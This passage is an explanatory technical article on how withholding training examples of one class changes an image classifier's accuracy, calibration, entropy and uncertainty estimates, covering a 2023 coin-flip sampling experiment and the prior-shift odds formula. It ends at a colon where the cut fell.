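# Withholding training data for one class: the effect on a neural network's accuracy, confidence and uncertainty

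## What a classifier's probabilities and entropy say about its uncertainty

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as cat, truck or ship. It learns the classes from pictures labelled with the correct class. A network usually makes more mistakes on a class when it has trained on few examples of it. If a network has trained on 5,000 pictures of each of nine classes but only 500 of the tenth, its users will want to know how many mistakes to expect on the tenth class and whether the network's outputs will give any warning of them. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.4 can be sent to a person to check, but one with a probability of 0.99 will probably be accepted unchecked.

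Researchers study the problem by taking a complete dataset and removing some or all of the training examples of one class, the withheld class. The retained fraction, r, is the share of that class's examples they keep, from 0 (complete removal) to 1 (the full data). In the example, r is 500/5,000, or 0.1. The removal leaves a dataset with class imbalance, where some classes have many more examples than others. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, is 10 here. The class prior of the tenth class, its share of the dataset, has dropped from 10% to 500 in 45,500, or about 1.1%.

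### Probabilities, confidence and entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. A formula named softmax turns the logits z into output probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the output probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result. The formula has no option for "none of these", so a picture unlike anything in the training set still gets probabilities that sum to one over the listed classes.

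There is some reason to take these numbers as real probabilities. The usual training penalty for each picture is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this penalty is lowest on average exactly when the outputs match the true probabilities of the classes given the picture. But that average is over the whole population of pictures, and a network trains on only a finite sample. Once it classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident, whether or not its accuracy on new pictures justifies that.

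Confidence uses only the top probability. Entropy takes in all of them:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With the base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. It is largest when every class has the same share, and for ten classes that maximum is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A few ten-class predictions show how the two scores behave:

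| Output probabilities | Confidence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one class, 0.01 shared equally by the other nine | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 on each of two classes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 on one class, 0.50 shared equally by the other nine | 0.50 | 2.58 |
| 0.28 on one class, 0.08 on each of the other nine | 0.28 | 3.14 |
| 0.10 on every class | 0.10 | 3.32 |

Of the two predictions with a confidence of 0.50, one splits the probability evenly between two classes, and the other gives half to one class and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Their entropies differ by more than 1.5 bits, although their confidence is the same. Neither score depends on the correct answer. If the network puts 0.99 on "dog", the entropy is 0.11 bits whether the picture shows a dog or a cat.

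Papers report entropy on different scales. Many use the natural logarithm, which measures entropy in nats and gives a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. Others, including *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024), divide by the maximum so that every score lies between 0 and 1. An entropy of 1.0 can therefore mean that the probability is split evenly between two classes, if the entropy is in bits, or among all ten, if it has been divided by the maximum.

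### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Entropy can be high for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlap between the classes and remains even with unlimited data. For example, some small, blurred pictures could show either a cat or a dog, and more training will not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data and should shrink as examples are added. Withholding training data should affect the epistemic part, because deleting 4,500 pictures of cats does not make cats look more like dogs.

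In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention. The same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another. For example, the ambiguity of a blurred photo of a cat is irreducible if the camera is fixed, but a better camera could reduce it.

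One set of output probabilities mixes both kinds. The standard way to separate them uses several networks, or several randomly varied versions of one network, and compares their predictions for the same picture:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy represents the aleatoric part, since it measures how uncertain each network is on average. The remainder, mutual information, is never negative and is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much the prediction depends on which network made it.

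Total entropy alone cannot show whether networks disagree or are each unsure between classes. Suppose two networks each assign probabilities to two classes. If both output 50/50, the average is 50/50 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network instead puts probability 1 on the first class and the other puts probability 1 on the second, the average and total are unchanged, but each network's own entropy is 0. The mutual information is then 1 bit and all the uncertainty is epistemic. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, make the same point with groups of four networks. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) has a three-class version, in which class confusion and outright disagreement both give a total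 entropy of 1.09 nats.

Real predictions usually fall between these extremes, and there mutual information can look surprisingly small. Let one network output 0.7 and 0.3, and the other 0.3 and 0.7. They choose opposite classes. The total is 1 bit, but the average entropy is 0.88 bits, which leaves only 0.12 bits of mutual information. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the known weaknesses of the measure, because it can understate disagreement between networks that are each unsure in a different way. (Vote entropy, the entropy of the tally of predicted classes, would give the full bit here.)

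None of these scores can detect the error when every network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the same wrong class, because the total entropy and both of its parts are then close to zero.

### Three ways to get several predictions

Thuy and Benoit note that a single network has no epistemic uncertainty by this measure, because the measure depends on disagreement between predictions and the network gives only one per input. Three methods supply the extra predictions.

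A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks of the same design whose output probabilities are averaged. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five networks, each with different random starting weights and a different shuffle of the data. They found that giving each network its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the results worse. In the standard method, all five networks therefore train on the same 500 pictures of the tenth class, and any disagreement about that class comes from the starting weights and the order of the data. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, though they take five times the computation of one network and their advantage shrinks when the individual networks' probabilities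 are well calibrated.

Monte Carlo (MC, meaning random sampling) dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on after training, run the same picture through the network many times and use the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. This takes little compute, but the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty because the network's outputs are similar whichever units are switched off. The dropout rate also affects both how the network learns and the size of the reported uncertainty, which makes scores hard to compare between settings.

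A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, often a bell curve with its own mean and variance. To predict, it averages the outputs from repeated random draws of the weights. In principle this is the most direct way to represent uncertainty, since scarce data should leave the weight distributions wide. But the distributions can't be calculated exactly for networks of useful size, and the common approximations concentrate around one of the many solutions that would fit the data. Gillis and Trappenberg report that these networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks.

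### Calibration, precision and recall

An uncertainty score is useful only if it tends to be higher when the network is wrong. A network is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A network is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident where it is lower.

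The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Because ECE averages over the whole test set, it can be 0 even when the network is badly calibrated on one class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of each of ten classes, and a network's confidence is always 0.90. If it is right on 95% of the pictures from the nine full classes and 45% of those from the withheld class, its overall accuracy is 90% and its ECE is 0, although its confidence on the withheld class is twice its accuracy. The example is artificial, but it shows why a rare class needs its calibration measured separately.

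Guo and colleagues made calibration a standard concern in 2017, when they found that a 110-layer network was far more confident than accurate on a 100-class image task, while an older 5-layer network was well calibrated. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, more recent networks are often better calibrated straight after training, and ECE depends on the choice of bins. The 2017 result is therefore not a general fact about neural networks, though it is still cited as one, and whether a network is overconfident on a withheld class has to be measured in each case.

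Measuring accuracy on one class also requires two numbers, recall and precision. Recall is the share of a class's pictures that the network assigns to it. Precision is the share of the pictures assigned to a class that belong there. In the example above, recall for the withheld class is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. If the network also assigns 50 pictures from other classes to the withheld class, precision is 450 out of 500, or 90%. So a network can miss more than half of a class's pictures and still usually be right when it assigns a picture to that class.

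### What the textbooks expect

The standard teaching is that a network is more uncertain about classes with few training examples. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Groningen (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), states without qualification that "Classes with lower number of training samples will have higher model uncertainty". (Model uncertainty is another name for epistemic uncertainty.) *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) similarly lists imbalanced training data among the causes of uncertainty in a network's learned weights. With few examples of a class, many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. Networks with different settings should then disagree about new pictures of that class, and mutual information should rise.

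The lecture notes give the example of a network trained on one cat and 100 dogs. It does fine on dogs, fails on many cats, and has very high softmax confidence for dog and very low for cat; more cat pictures would raise its confidence for cat. However, a low probability for cat can mean high confidence in the wrong answer. With two classes, a cat picture that gets 0.05 for cat gets 0.95 for dog, which is a confident mistake with an entropy of 0.29 bits. A cat picture that gets 0.45 for cat is also misclassified, but the confidence of 0.55 and entropy of 0.99 bits show that the network is uncertain. Both cases fit the description in the notes, but only the second supports the expectation that the network will be uncertain about a class with few examples. The notes also cite a result on laser scans of street scenes, where classes with fewer examples had higher entropy. This is closer to the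 expected effect, although entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty and some rare classes may simply be harder to recognise.

There is direct evidence that epistemic uncertainty does not always fall as the training data grows. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. From about a thousand training pictures upwards, mutual information fell as the data grew, as theory predicts. Below that, it rose with more data and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They left the cause open. Because they shrank the whole training set, their result does not settle what happens when one class is scarce and the other nine are full, which is the case tested in the rest of the text. Epistemic uncertainty has no true value to check a score against, so the test has to be a comparison. An experimenter can lower r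 for one class and see whether confidence falls, or entropy and mutual information rise, as errors on that class increase.

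## The 2023 experiment that withheld part of one class

In *Synaptic Sampling of Neural Networks* (2023), Aimone, Severa and Smith had no true uncertainty to check their uncertainty score against. They therefore removed part of the training data for one class, trained a network on the rest, and checked whether the score rose more for that class than for the others.

All three worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory, and were mainly interested in hardware. Engineers can build tiny devices that settle at random into one of two states, with adjustable odds. Aimone and colleagues used simulations on ordinary computers to study whether such devices could run a neural network many times, a little differently each time, to show how uncertain its answer is. The withholding experiment takes up only a few paragraphs of the paper.

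### The coin-flip method

A neural network's weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing from one unit to the next, can normally take any value. Aimone and colleagues kept every weight between −1 and 1 during training so that its size could later serve as a probability.

After training, they made a sampled network by replacing each weight with the result of a weighted coin flip. A weight of 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and a weight of −0.7 becomes −1 with the same probability and 0 otherwise. The biases, which are constants that each unit adds to its input, stay as trained. Aimone and Safonov defined the method for weights between 0 and 1 in *Mapping Stochastic Devices to Probabilistic Algorithms* in 2021, and the 2023 version added negative weights.

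A weight of 0.7 still averages 0.7 over many flips, so the total signal into a unit in the first sampled layer is correct on average. The unit's output may not be correct on average, because the unit applies a nonlinear function to its total, such as ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. Suppose a unit's total is +1 in half of the sampled networks and −1 in the other half. The average total is 0, and ReLU turns 0 into 0, but the unit's outputs are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The average of many sampled networks therefore differs from the trained network.

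For each test picture, Aimone and colleagues made 1,000 sampled networks with fresh coin flips and ran the picture through each. The class with the highest output in a sampled network gets one vote, and the class with the most votes is the method's answer. They computed the vote entropy by using each class's share of the votes in place of the output probability in the ordinary entropy formula. They also reported what they called information, which is the maximum entropy (3.32 bits for ten classes) minus the vote entropy.

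Suppose the picture shows a handwritten 4, and 700 sampled networks choose 4, 200 choose 9 and 100 choose 7. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the vote entropy is

0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.16 bits

where 0.51, 2.32 and 3.32 are minus the base-2 logarithms of the shares. Other tallies for the same picture give these results:

| Votes out of 1,000 | Answer | Vote entropy (bits) | Information (bits) |
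|---|---|---|---|
| 950 for 4, 50 for 9 | 4 | 0.29 | 3.04 |
| 700 for 4, 200 for 9, 100 for 7 | 4 | 1.16 | 2.17 |
| 700 for 9, 200 for 4, 100 for 7 | 9 | 1.16 | 2.17 |
| 300 for 4, 200 for 9, 150 for 7, 50 for each of the other seven | 4 | 2.91 | 0.41 |

The second and third tallies have the same entropy, but only one gives the right answer. The last tally gives the right answer even though 70% of the sampled networks predicted the wrong class.

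The tally from 1,000 votes is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.014 for a true vote share of 0.30. In *Sampling Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the text of a patent application covering the method, accuracy levels off after 300 or 400 samples.

### The networks and their accuracy

Aimone and colleagues used three standard sets of small pictures, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing in the same format, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For the first two they trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives signals from every unit in the layer before. It had 784 inputs (one per pixel), 400 hidden units and 10 outputs. (Their description of the method gives 40 hidden units, but their results table gives 400, as does the 2021 report, so the 40 is probably a misprint.)

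They also trained convolutional networks, which first scan the picture with small filters. The one for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had 32 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 100 and 10 units. The one for CIFAR-10 had three layers of filters and three fully connected layers. They flipped coins only for the fully connected layers. They trained the networks conventionally, with 100 passes through the data, batches of 100 pictures, dropout and the usual penalty for giving the right class a low probability.

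| Dataset | Network | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 87.9% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Sampling barely reduced accuracy in the convolutional networks. In the fully connected network, it reduced accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on MNIST and by more than 22 on Fashion-MNIST, where the vote classified almost all boots as sandals, though boot often received the second most votes. These networks had trained on the complete data, so sampling alone can greatly reduce accuracy on a class even when none of its examples are withheld.

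Single sampled networks did far worse than the vote. Their accuracy on MNIST was about 30%, though a few scored as low as 20% or as high as 50%. The patent application gives the same figures for an earlier fully connected network with 200 hidden units and weights between 0 and 1. That network was 95.35% accurate when run normally and 94.78% accurate by vote.

If the average sampled network is right on 30% of the digits, the correct class gets 30% of the votes on an average digit. The entropy of a tally can't be lower than minus the base-2 logarithm of its largest share, which is 1.74 bits for a share of 0.30. The correct class can have a slightly larger share on the digits that the vote gets right, but the entropy on those digits must still average about 1.65 bits or more. That is half the maximum, even though the network was trained on all the data and classifies these digits correctly.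 The convolutional networks may have had much lower entropies, since their vote nearly matched the trained network.

A low average share also makes the votes hard to use as a measure of confidence. The patent application proposes using the winning class's share of the votes as the confidence and comparing it with a threshold such as 80% or 90%. With an average share of 30%, the correct class could reach 80% on fewer than four digits in ten, although the vote is right on about 95% of all digits.

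There is some evidence that the vote entropy carries information despite this noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 with full training data, pictures that the vote classified correctly mostly had low entropy, and misclassified pictures were much more likely to have high entropy. The second-place votes also went to classes that look alike. The digits 4, 7 and 9 drew votes from one another, as did 3 and 2, and 3 and 5, but not 2 and 5. The training labels don't indicate which digits look alike, so the network must have learned this from the pictures.

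### Removing part of the class

Aimone and colleagues went back to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and removed a fraction of the training pictures of one class. They varied this fraction, which amounts to testing several values of r. They trained networks on the reduced data, sampled them as before, and averaged the vote entropy over the test pictures of the withheld class and, for comparison, over those of the fully represented classes.

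The researchers predicted that accuracy would fall when a class is scarce, which they called the naive prediction, and that entropy would rise most for the withheld class. The results matched these predictions. On MNIST, the withheld class's average vote entropy rose and the information fell, and the researchers describe the CIFAR-10 results as comparable. They also describe "generally higher entropy, especially with the underrepresented class", which suggests that entropy rose for the other nine classes too, but by less.

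The retained fractions and the entropies appear only in a chart, so the text supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not about its size. The fractions matter because r = 0.1 would leave about 600 of MNIST's roughly 6,000 training pictures of a digit, which is often enough to learn it quite well, while r = 0.001 would leave about six. An effect that appears only at r = 0.001 would be of little use to someone whose rare class has a few hundred examples.

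The text also does not name the withheld class, though a caption mentions "certain classes", so the experimenters may have tried more than one. The choice could change the result, because a 1 is easy to tell from other digits and a 9 is easily mistaken for a 4. The text does not give the number of training runs or the spread between them either. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights will differ somewhat in their average entropy for any class, so a small rise in entropy is hard to interpret without knowing the size of that difference.

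One of the accuracy results suggests that such differences could be large. Aimone and colleagues repeated the sampling with the coin-flip probabilities rounded to one of 16 levels, as imperfect hardware might require. Rounding should make the sampled networks slightly worse, and it did on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the fully connected network's accuracy by vote rose from 65.3% to 69.3%. If rounding can raise accuracy by four points, a new set of starting weights could plausibly change it as much.

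The direction of the effect is still probably right, because it appeared on two datasets with different kinds of pictures and matches what theory predicts for a class with few examples.

The most important omission is the accuracy on the withheld class, which Aimone and colleagues predicted would fall. It very likely did, but without the figure nobody can compare the rise in entropy with the rise in errors. The average entropy can also rise while the network stays confident in its wrong answers. Suppose that with full data, each of the 1,000 test pictures of a class has a vote entropy of 1.0 bit. After withholding, 700 are still right, with an entropy of 2.0 bits each, and 300 are wrong, with an entropy of 0.2 bits each. The class average has risen to 1.46 bits, as predicted, but every wrong answer has a lower entropy than any picture had before. The experimenters had already plotted the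 entropies of right and wrong answers separately for the full data. The same plot for the withheld class alone would show whether this happened.

### What the spread of votes measures

The vote entropy, which Aimone and colleagues present as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, may not be a clean estimate of it. The randomness of a coin flip depends only on the size of the trained weight w, since its variance is |w| × (1 − |w|). The variance is zero for weights of −1, 0 and 1 and largest for weights of 0.5 and −0.5. In a Bayesian neural network, the randomness of a weight should also depend on the amount of training data. Here, a weight of 0.5 is equally random whether training set it with 5,000 pictures or with five. Withholding data can change the votes only by changing the trained weights, for example by leaving the withheld class with a weaker signal that random flips overturn more easily.

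The sampled networks are also a strange set of models to compare. Disagreement between models shows epistemic uncertainty when they all fit the training data about equally well, as they roughly do in a deep ensemble. The same is roughly true in active learning, where vote entropy originated in the 1990s and a program asks for labels on the examples that a committee of trained models disagrees about. A network that classifies only 30% of handwritten digits correctly fits the data poorly, and much of the disagreement between such networks comes from the damage that the coin flips did to them.

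Vote entropy may be better thought of as a measure of how easily random damage changes the network's answer, though such a measure can still be useful. *Neural Uncertainty Estimation for Alignment*, a post on the AI research website Alignment Forum, covers methods that add noise to a network and treat its output as uncertain if the noise changes it easily. Its author calls the version with dropout "theoretically silly" but adds that it works well enough in experiments to have kept people's interest. Aimone and colleagues note that they did not use Bayesian training, ask what the distributions of votes represent, and point to the second-place votes as a sign that the distributions contain real structure. But a 4 would still resemble a 9 however many digits a network trained on, so the resemblance is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to epistemic.

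### Vote entropy and ordinary entropy

Most people run a classifier once and look at its output probabilities. Vote entropy can differ a lot from the entropy of those probabilities, because each vote records only the most probable class. A sampled network that gives cat a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as one vote for cat. The table compares vote entropy with the entropy of the averaged probabilities and with mutual information in three two-class cases.

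| Outputs of the sampled networks | Vote entropy (bits) | Entropy of the averaged probabilities (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give cat 0.55 and dog 0.45 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Half give cat 0.55, half give dog 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Half give cat 0.99, half give dog 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

In the first case, every network is nearly undecided but they all vote for the same class, so vote entropy is zero despite the uncertainty. In the second, a tiny change in the probabilities splits the vote evenly, which gives the same vote entropy as if the networks had confidently predicted different classes.

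The trained network, run without coin flips, could give a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class for a picture of the withheld class, which is an entropy of 0.08 bits with two classes, even if the votes of its sampled versions were widely scattered. Aimone and colleagues ran the network this way to measure its accuracy but computed entropy only from the votes. Their result therefore leaves open whether a network run normally would show any sign of uncertainty about a class with few examples, and whether the 1,000 extra runs give the user any information that the ordinary probabilities would not.

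### Few examples or low frequency

Removing pictures of one class reduces both the number of examples the network can learn from and the class prior, which is the class's share of the training data. At r = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the class has only 500 pictures, which make up 1.1% of the data instead of the 10% they would make up if every class had 500. Aimone and colleagues expected the entropy to rise because the network would learn the class less well. But a lower prior also moves probability away from a class, even if the network has plenty of examples of it.

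The frequency effect could raise the vote entropy even without a lack of knowledge. Suppose that with full data a typical picture of the withheld class gets 900 votes for its own class and 100 for a similar one, for a vote entropy of 0.47 bits. If the lower frequency shifts 400 votes to the similar class, the tally becomes 500 to 500 and the entropy rises to 1 bit. If it shifts another 400, the tally becomes 100 to 900 and the entropy returns to 0.47 bits, but the answer is now wrong. So as r falls, the vote entropy can rise and then fall while the errors keep increasing, and a comparison at moderate values of r could show only the rise.

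The rise in entropy may come from too few examples of the class, from its lower frequency in the training data, or from both. To tell these causes apart, the experimenters would have needed another network in which only one of them had changed, such as one trained on equally few pictures of every class, but they describe no such control.

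## What a lower class frequency alone does to the probabilities

Suppose a network has trained on so many pictures that its output probabilities are exactly right for the mix of classes in its training data. If an experimenter deletes nine tenths of the cats from that dataset, plenty of cats remain, and the only real change is that they are less common. This alone changes the correct probabilities, and a short formula gives the new ones.

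### The odds formula

Suppose every class in a dataset is equally common, and of every 1,000 pictures that look like a particular photo of a cat, 990 show cats and 10 show dogs. The correct probability of cat for that photo is then 0.99. If we delete nine in ten cat pictures at random, 99 cats and 10 dogs remain, and the correct probability falls to 99/109, or 0.908. It falls even though the photo is the same and the network has learned just as much about what cats look like.

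In general, let q be the probability of the withheld class under balanced data and q′ the probability after withholding. Deletion keeps a fraction r of the withheld class's pictures and all of the others, so

q′ = rq / (rq + 1 − q)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. Withholding multiplies the odds of the withheld class by r. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which become 9.9 to 1 at r = 0.1.

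Bayes' rule leads to the same result. The probability of a class, given a picture, is proportional to the class prior times the density, which measures how common such pictures are within the class. Random deletion leaves the densities unchanged and multiplies the withheld class's prior by r relative to every other prior, however many other classes there are. In the network's last layer, this amounts to lowering the withheld class's logit for every picture by ln(1/r), which is 2.3 at r = 0.1 and 4.6 at r = 0.01.

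*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves this result for two classes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the version for any number of classes and describes it as already well known. That version multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old prior, then rescales the results to sum to one. With ten classes and r = 0.1, the ratio is 0.11 for the withheld class and 1.1 for each of the others, which again lowers the withheld class's probability from 0.99 to 0.908.

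Both derivations assume that whether a picture is deleted depends only on its class. If an experimenter removed the blurriest cat pictures first, the typical cat picture in the training set would change, and the formula would no longer hold.

### Entropy rises and then falls

The table applies the formula to three pictures of the withheld class. For each picture, the probability is split between the correct class and one other class. Each cell gives the probability of the correct class, with the entropy in bits in brackets.

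| r | Easy picture (q = 0.9999) | Typical picture (q = 0.99) | Hard picture (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 (0.00) | 0.990 (0.08) | 0.600 (0.97) |
| 0.1 | 0.999 (0.01) | 0.908 (0.44) | 0.130 (0.56) |
| 0.01 | 0.990 (0.08) | 0.497 (1.00) | 0.015 (0.11) |
| 0.001 | 0.909 (0.44) | 0.090 (0.44) | 0.001 (0.02) |
| 0.0001 | 0.500 (1.00) | 0.010 (0.08) | under 0.001 (0.00) |

For the typical picture, entropy rises from 0.08 bits with full data to 1 bit at r = 0.01, where the network is undecided, and then falls. At r = 0.001 the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.91. At r = 0.0001 that probability is 0.99, and entropy is back to 0.08 bits. An experimenter who compared only full data and r = 0.0001 would find no change in entropy.

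The entropy of the hard picture starts near its maximum, so it can rise almost no further. By r = 0.1 the network gives the rival class a probability of 0.87. The easy picture is still classified correctly at r = 0.001, and its entropy peaks only at r = 0.0001. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so r = 0.0001 would mean keeping half a picture. The entropy of many easy pictures would therefore never reach its peak in a real experiment.

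With one rival, the peak comes where r = (1 − q)/q, and the answer changes at the same point. Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, prove a more general result for the same idealised case of unlimited data. For any two classes and any item, there is exactly one prevalence (their term for the class prior) at which the item is equally likely to belong to either class, and the ratio of the two densities determines it. In a two-class dataset, that prevalence is 1 − q. The typical picture changes class when its own class falls to 1% of the data, and the hard picture when its class falls to 40%. The amount of data that can be withheld from a class before the answer changes thus depends on how much the class overlaps with its nearest rival.

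The formula alone can also make a class's average entropy rise while its wrong answers look confident, a case that the 2023 experiment left open. Suppose a test set has 100 pictures of the withheld class, 60 easy, 30 typical and 10 hard, with the values of q in the table. With full data, the network gets all 100 right, with an average entropy of 0.12 bits. At r = 0.001, it gets only the 60 easy ones right and the average entropy rises to 0.40 bits, but the right answers now have an entropy of 0.44 bits and the wrong ones average 0.33 bits.

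The fall in entropy depends on there being one main rival. With several rivals, the total entropy is

H′ = h(q′) + (1 − q′) × H_rest

where h(q′) is the entropy of a two-way choice between the withheld class and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy of the other classes' probabilities once they have been rescaled to sum to one. Withholding does not change H_rest, since it raises all the other probabilities by the same factor. With a single rival H_rest is 0, which gives the table above. If the remaining 0.01 of the typical picture were spread evenly over nine rivals, H_rest would be 3.17 bits. Total entropy would go from 0.11 bits at full data to 0.73 at r = 0.1, 2.59 at r = 0.01 and 3.32 at r = 0.001, and it would still be 3.17 bits if the class were removed completely. The network would get such a picture wrong but would be visibly unsure of it.

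Real pictures are probably closer to the case with one rival class, as in the 2023 experiment, where the digits 4, 7 and 9 took votes from one another. The formula therefore predicts confident mistakes mostly for classes with a close lookalike, and more visible uncertainty for unusual-looking classes.

### The effect on the classes it resembles

The formula also changes the probabilities for pictures of the other classes. Suppose a picture of a dog has a probability of 0.2 for cat and 0.8 for dog under balanced data. If only a tenth of the cat pictures are kept for training (r = 0.1), the probability of cat falls to 0.024 and that of dog rises to 0.976. The entropy drops from 0.72 bits to 0.17. The network becomes much more confident that the picture shows a dog, although the dog training data hasn't changed. On a balanced test set that confidence is too high, because only 80% of the pictures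 that look like this are dogs.

Some dogs that the full-data network mistook for cats are now classified correctly. A dog image whose cat probability was 0.6 drops to 0.13 and gets the right label. Recall for dogs rises as recall for cats falls, so overall accuracy may understate the loss on cats.

The network is underconfident on the rare occasions when it answers "cat". With one rival and r = 0.1, it answers cat only if the balanced probability of cat is above 1/(1 + r), or 0.909, so on a balanced test set at least 91% of those answers are right. Its confidence in them can be much lower. For example, it gives a picture with a balanced probability of 0.95 a probability of only 0.655. The same network is overconfident when it answers dog for something that looks a bit like a cat.

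### Why this is not a lack of knowledge

None of these changes comes from having too little data. If five networks in a deep ensemble were trained on the imagined huge dataset at r = 0.01, each would give the typical cat photo a 0.497 probability of being a cat. Because the networks would agree, the mutual information would be 0 and all of the entropy, about 1 bit, would count as aleatoric.

Aleatoric uncertainty can rise even when cats look no more like dogs than before. Patrone and Kearsley define an item's irreducible uncertainty as one minus its largest true class probability, which depends on the class prior as well as on the densities. Deleting cats at random does not change the overlap between the classes, but it changes which class is more probable for a picture in the overlap. A rise in total entropy at moderate r is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network's entropy reflects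 its ignorance of a class.

The new probabilities, including 0.497 for that photo, are correct as long as cats are as rare in use as in the thinned training data. They become wrong if cats are more common in use. This mismatch is usually called label shift, which *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) defines as a change in the class priors between training and test data while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

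A withholding experiment deliberately creates label shift, because the experimenter thins one class in the training set and normally leaves the test set balanced. If the experimenter thinned that class by the same fraction in the test set, the shift would disappear and the ideal network would be perfectly calibrated. At r = 0.001 it would still call the typical cat photo a dog, and would be right to, because most of the pictures that look like that photo would now be dogs. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) cites earlier work which found that probability estimates under imbalance were too low for the rare class even when overall calibration looked good.

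In medicine the shift often runs in the opposite direction. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Suppose a model trained on such data gives a patient a probability of 0.9, but the disease affects only 1% of the population where doctors use the model. Multiplying the patient's odds of 9 to 1 by 1/99 gives the correct probability, 0.083. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers intentionally train many medical scoring rules on data that is more balanced than the population where the rules are used. A user who knows the class proportions in both the training data and that population can apply the formula in reverse to remove the shift.

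### Where real networks depart from the formula

Elkan points out that the theorem is about true probabilities and does not depend on how a learning method estimates them. Applying it to a network requires assuming that the network's outputs are close to the true probabilities under the class frequencies in its training data. Saerens and colleagues state this condition as a requirement that training reach the minimum of its criterion. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) extends the argument to deep networks, but only if the network's capacity meets a condition.

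A small network's outputs can come close to the true probabilities. Saerens and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units on artificial data, with 500 examples of each of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the raw outputs were right 90.1% of the time, and outputs adjusted with the formula 94.0%. The adjustment could hardly have helped that much if the raw outputs had been far from the true probabilities.

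Large image networks are a harder case, because they can fit their training data perfectly. The derivation counted 990 cats and 10 dogs that look alike, but a real dataset has one copy of each picture with one label. A network that reaches zero training error can give every training cat a probability near 1 for cat, whether r is 1 or 0.01. Class frequency can then affect only the probabilities for new pictures, and Bayes' rule does not determine by how much. With few examples, the network also overfits, which can change the probabilities further.

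Several results suggest that the frequency effect in trained models is real but does not match the formula exactly:

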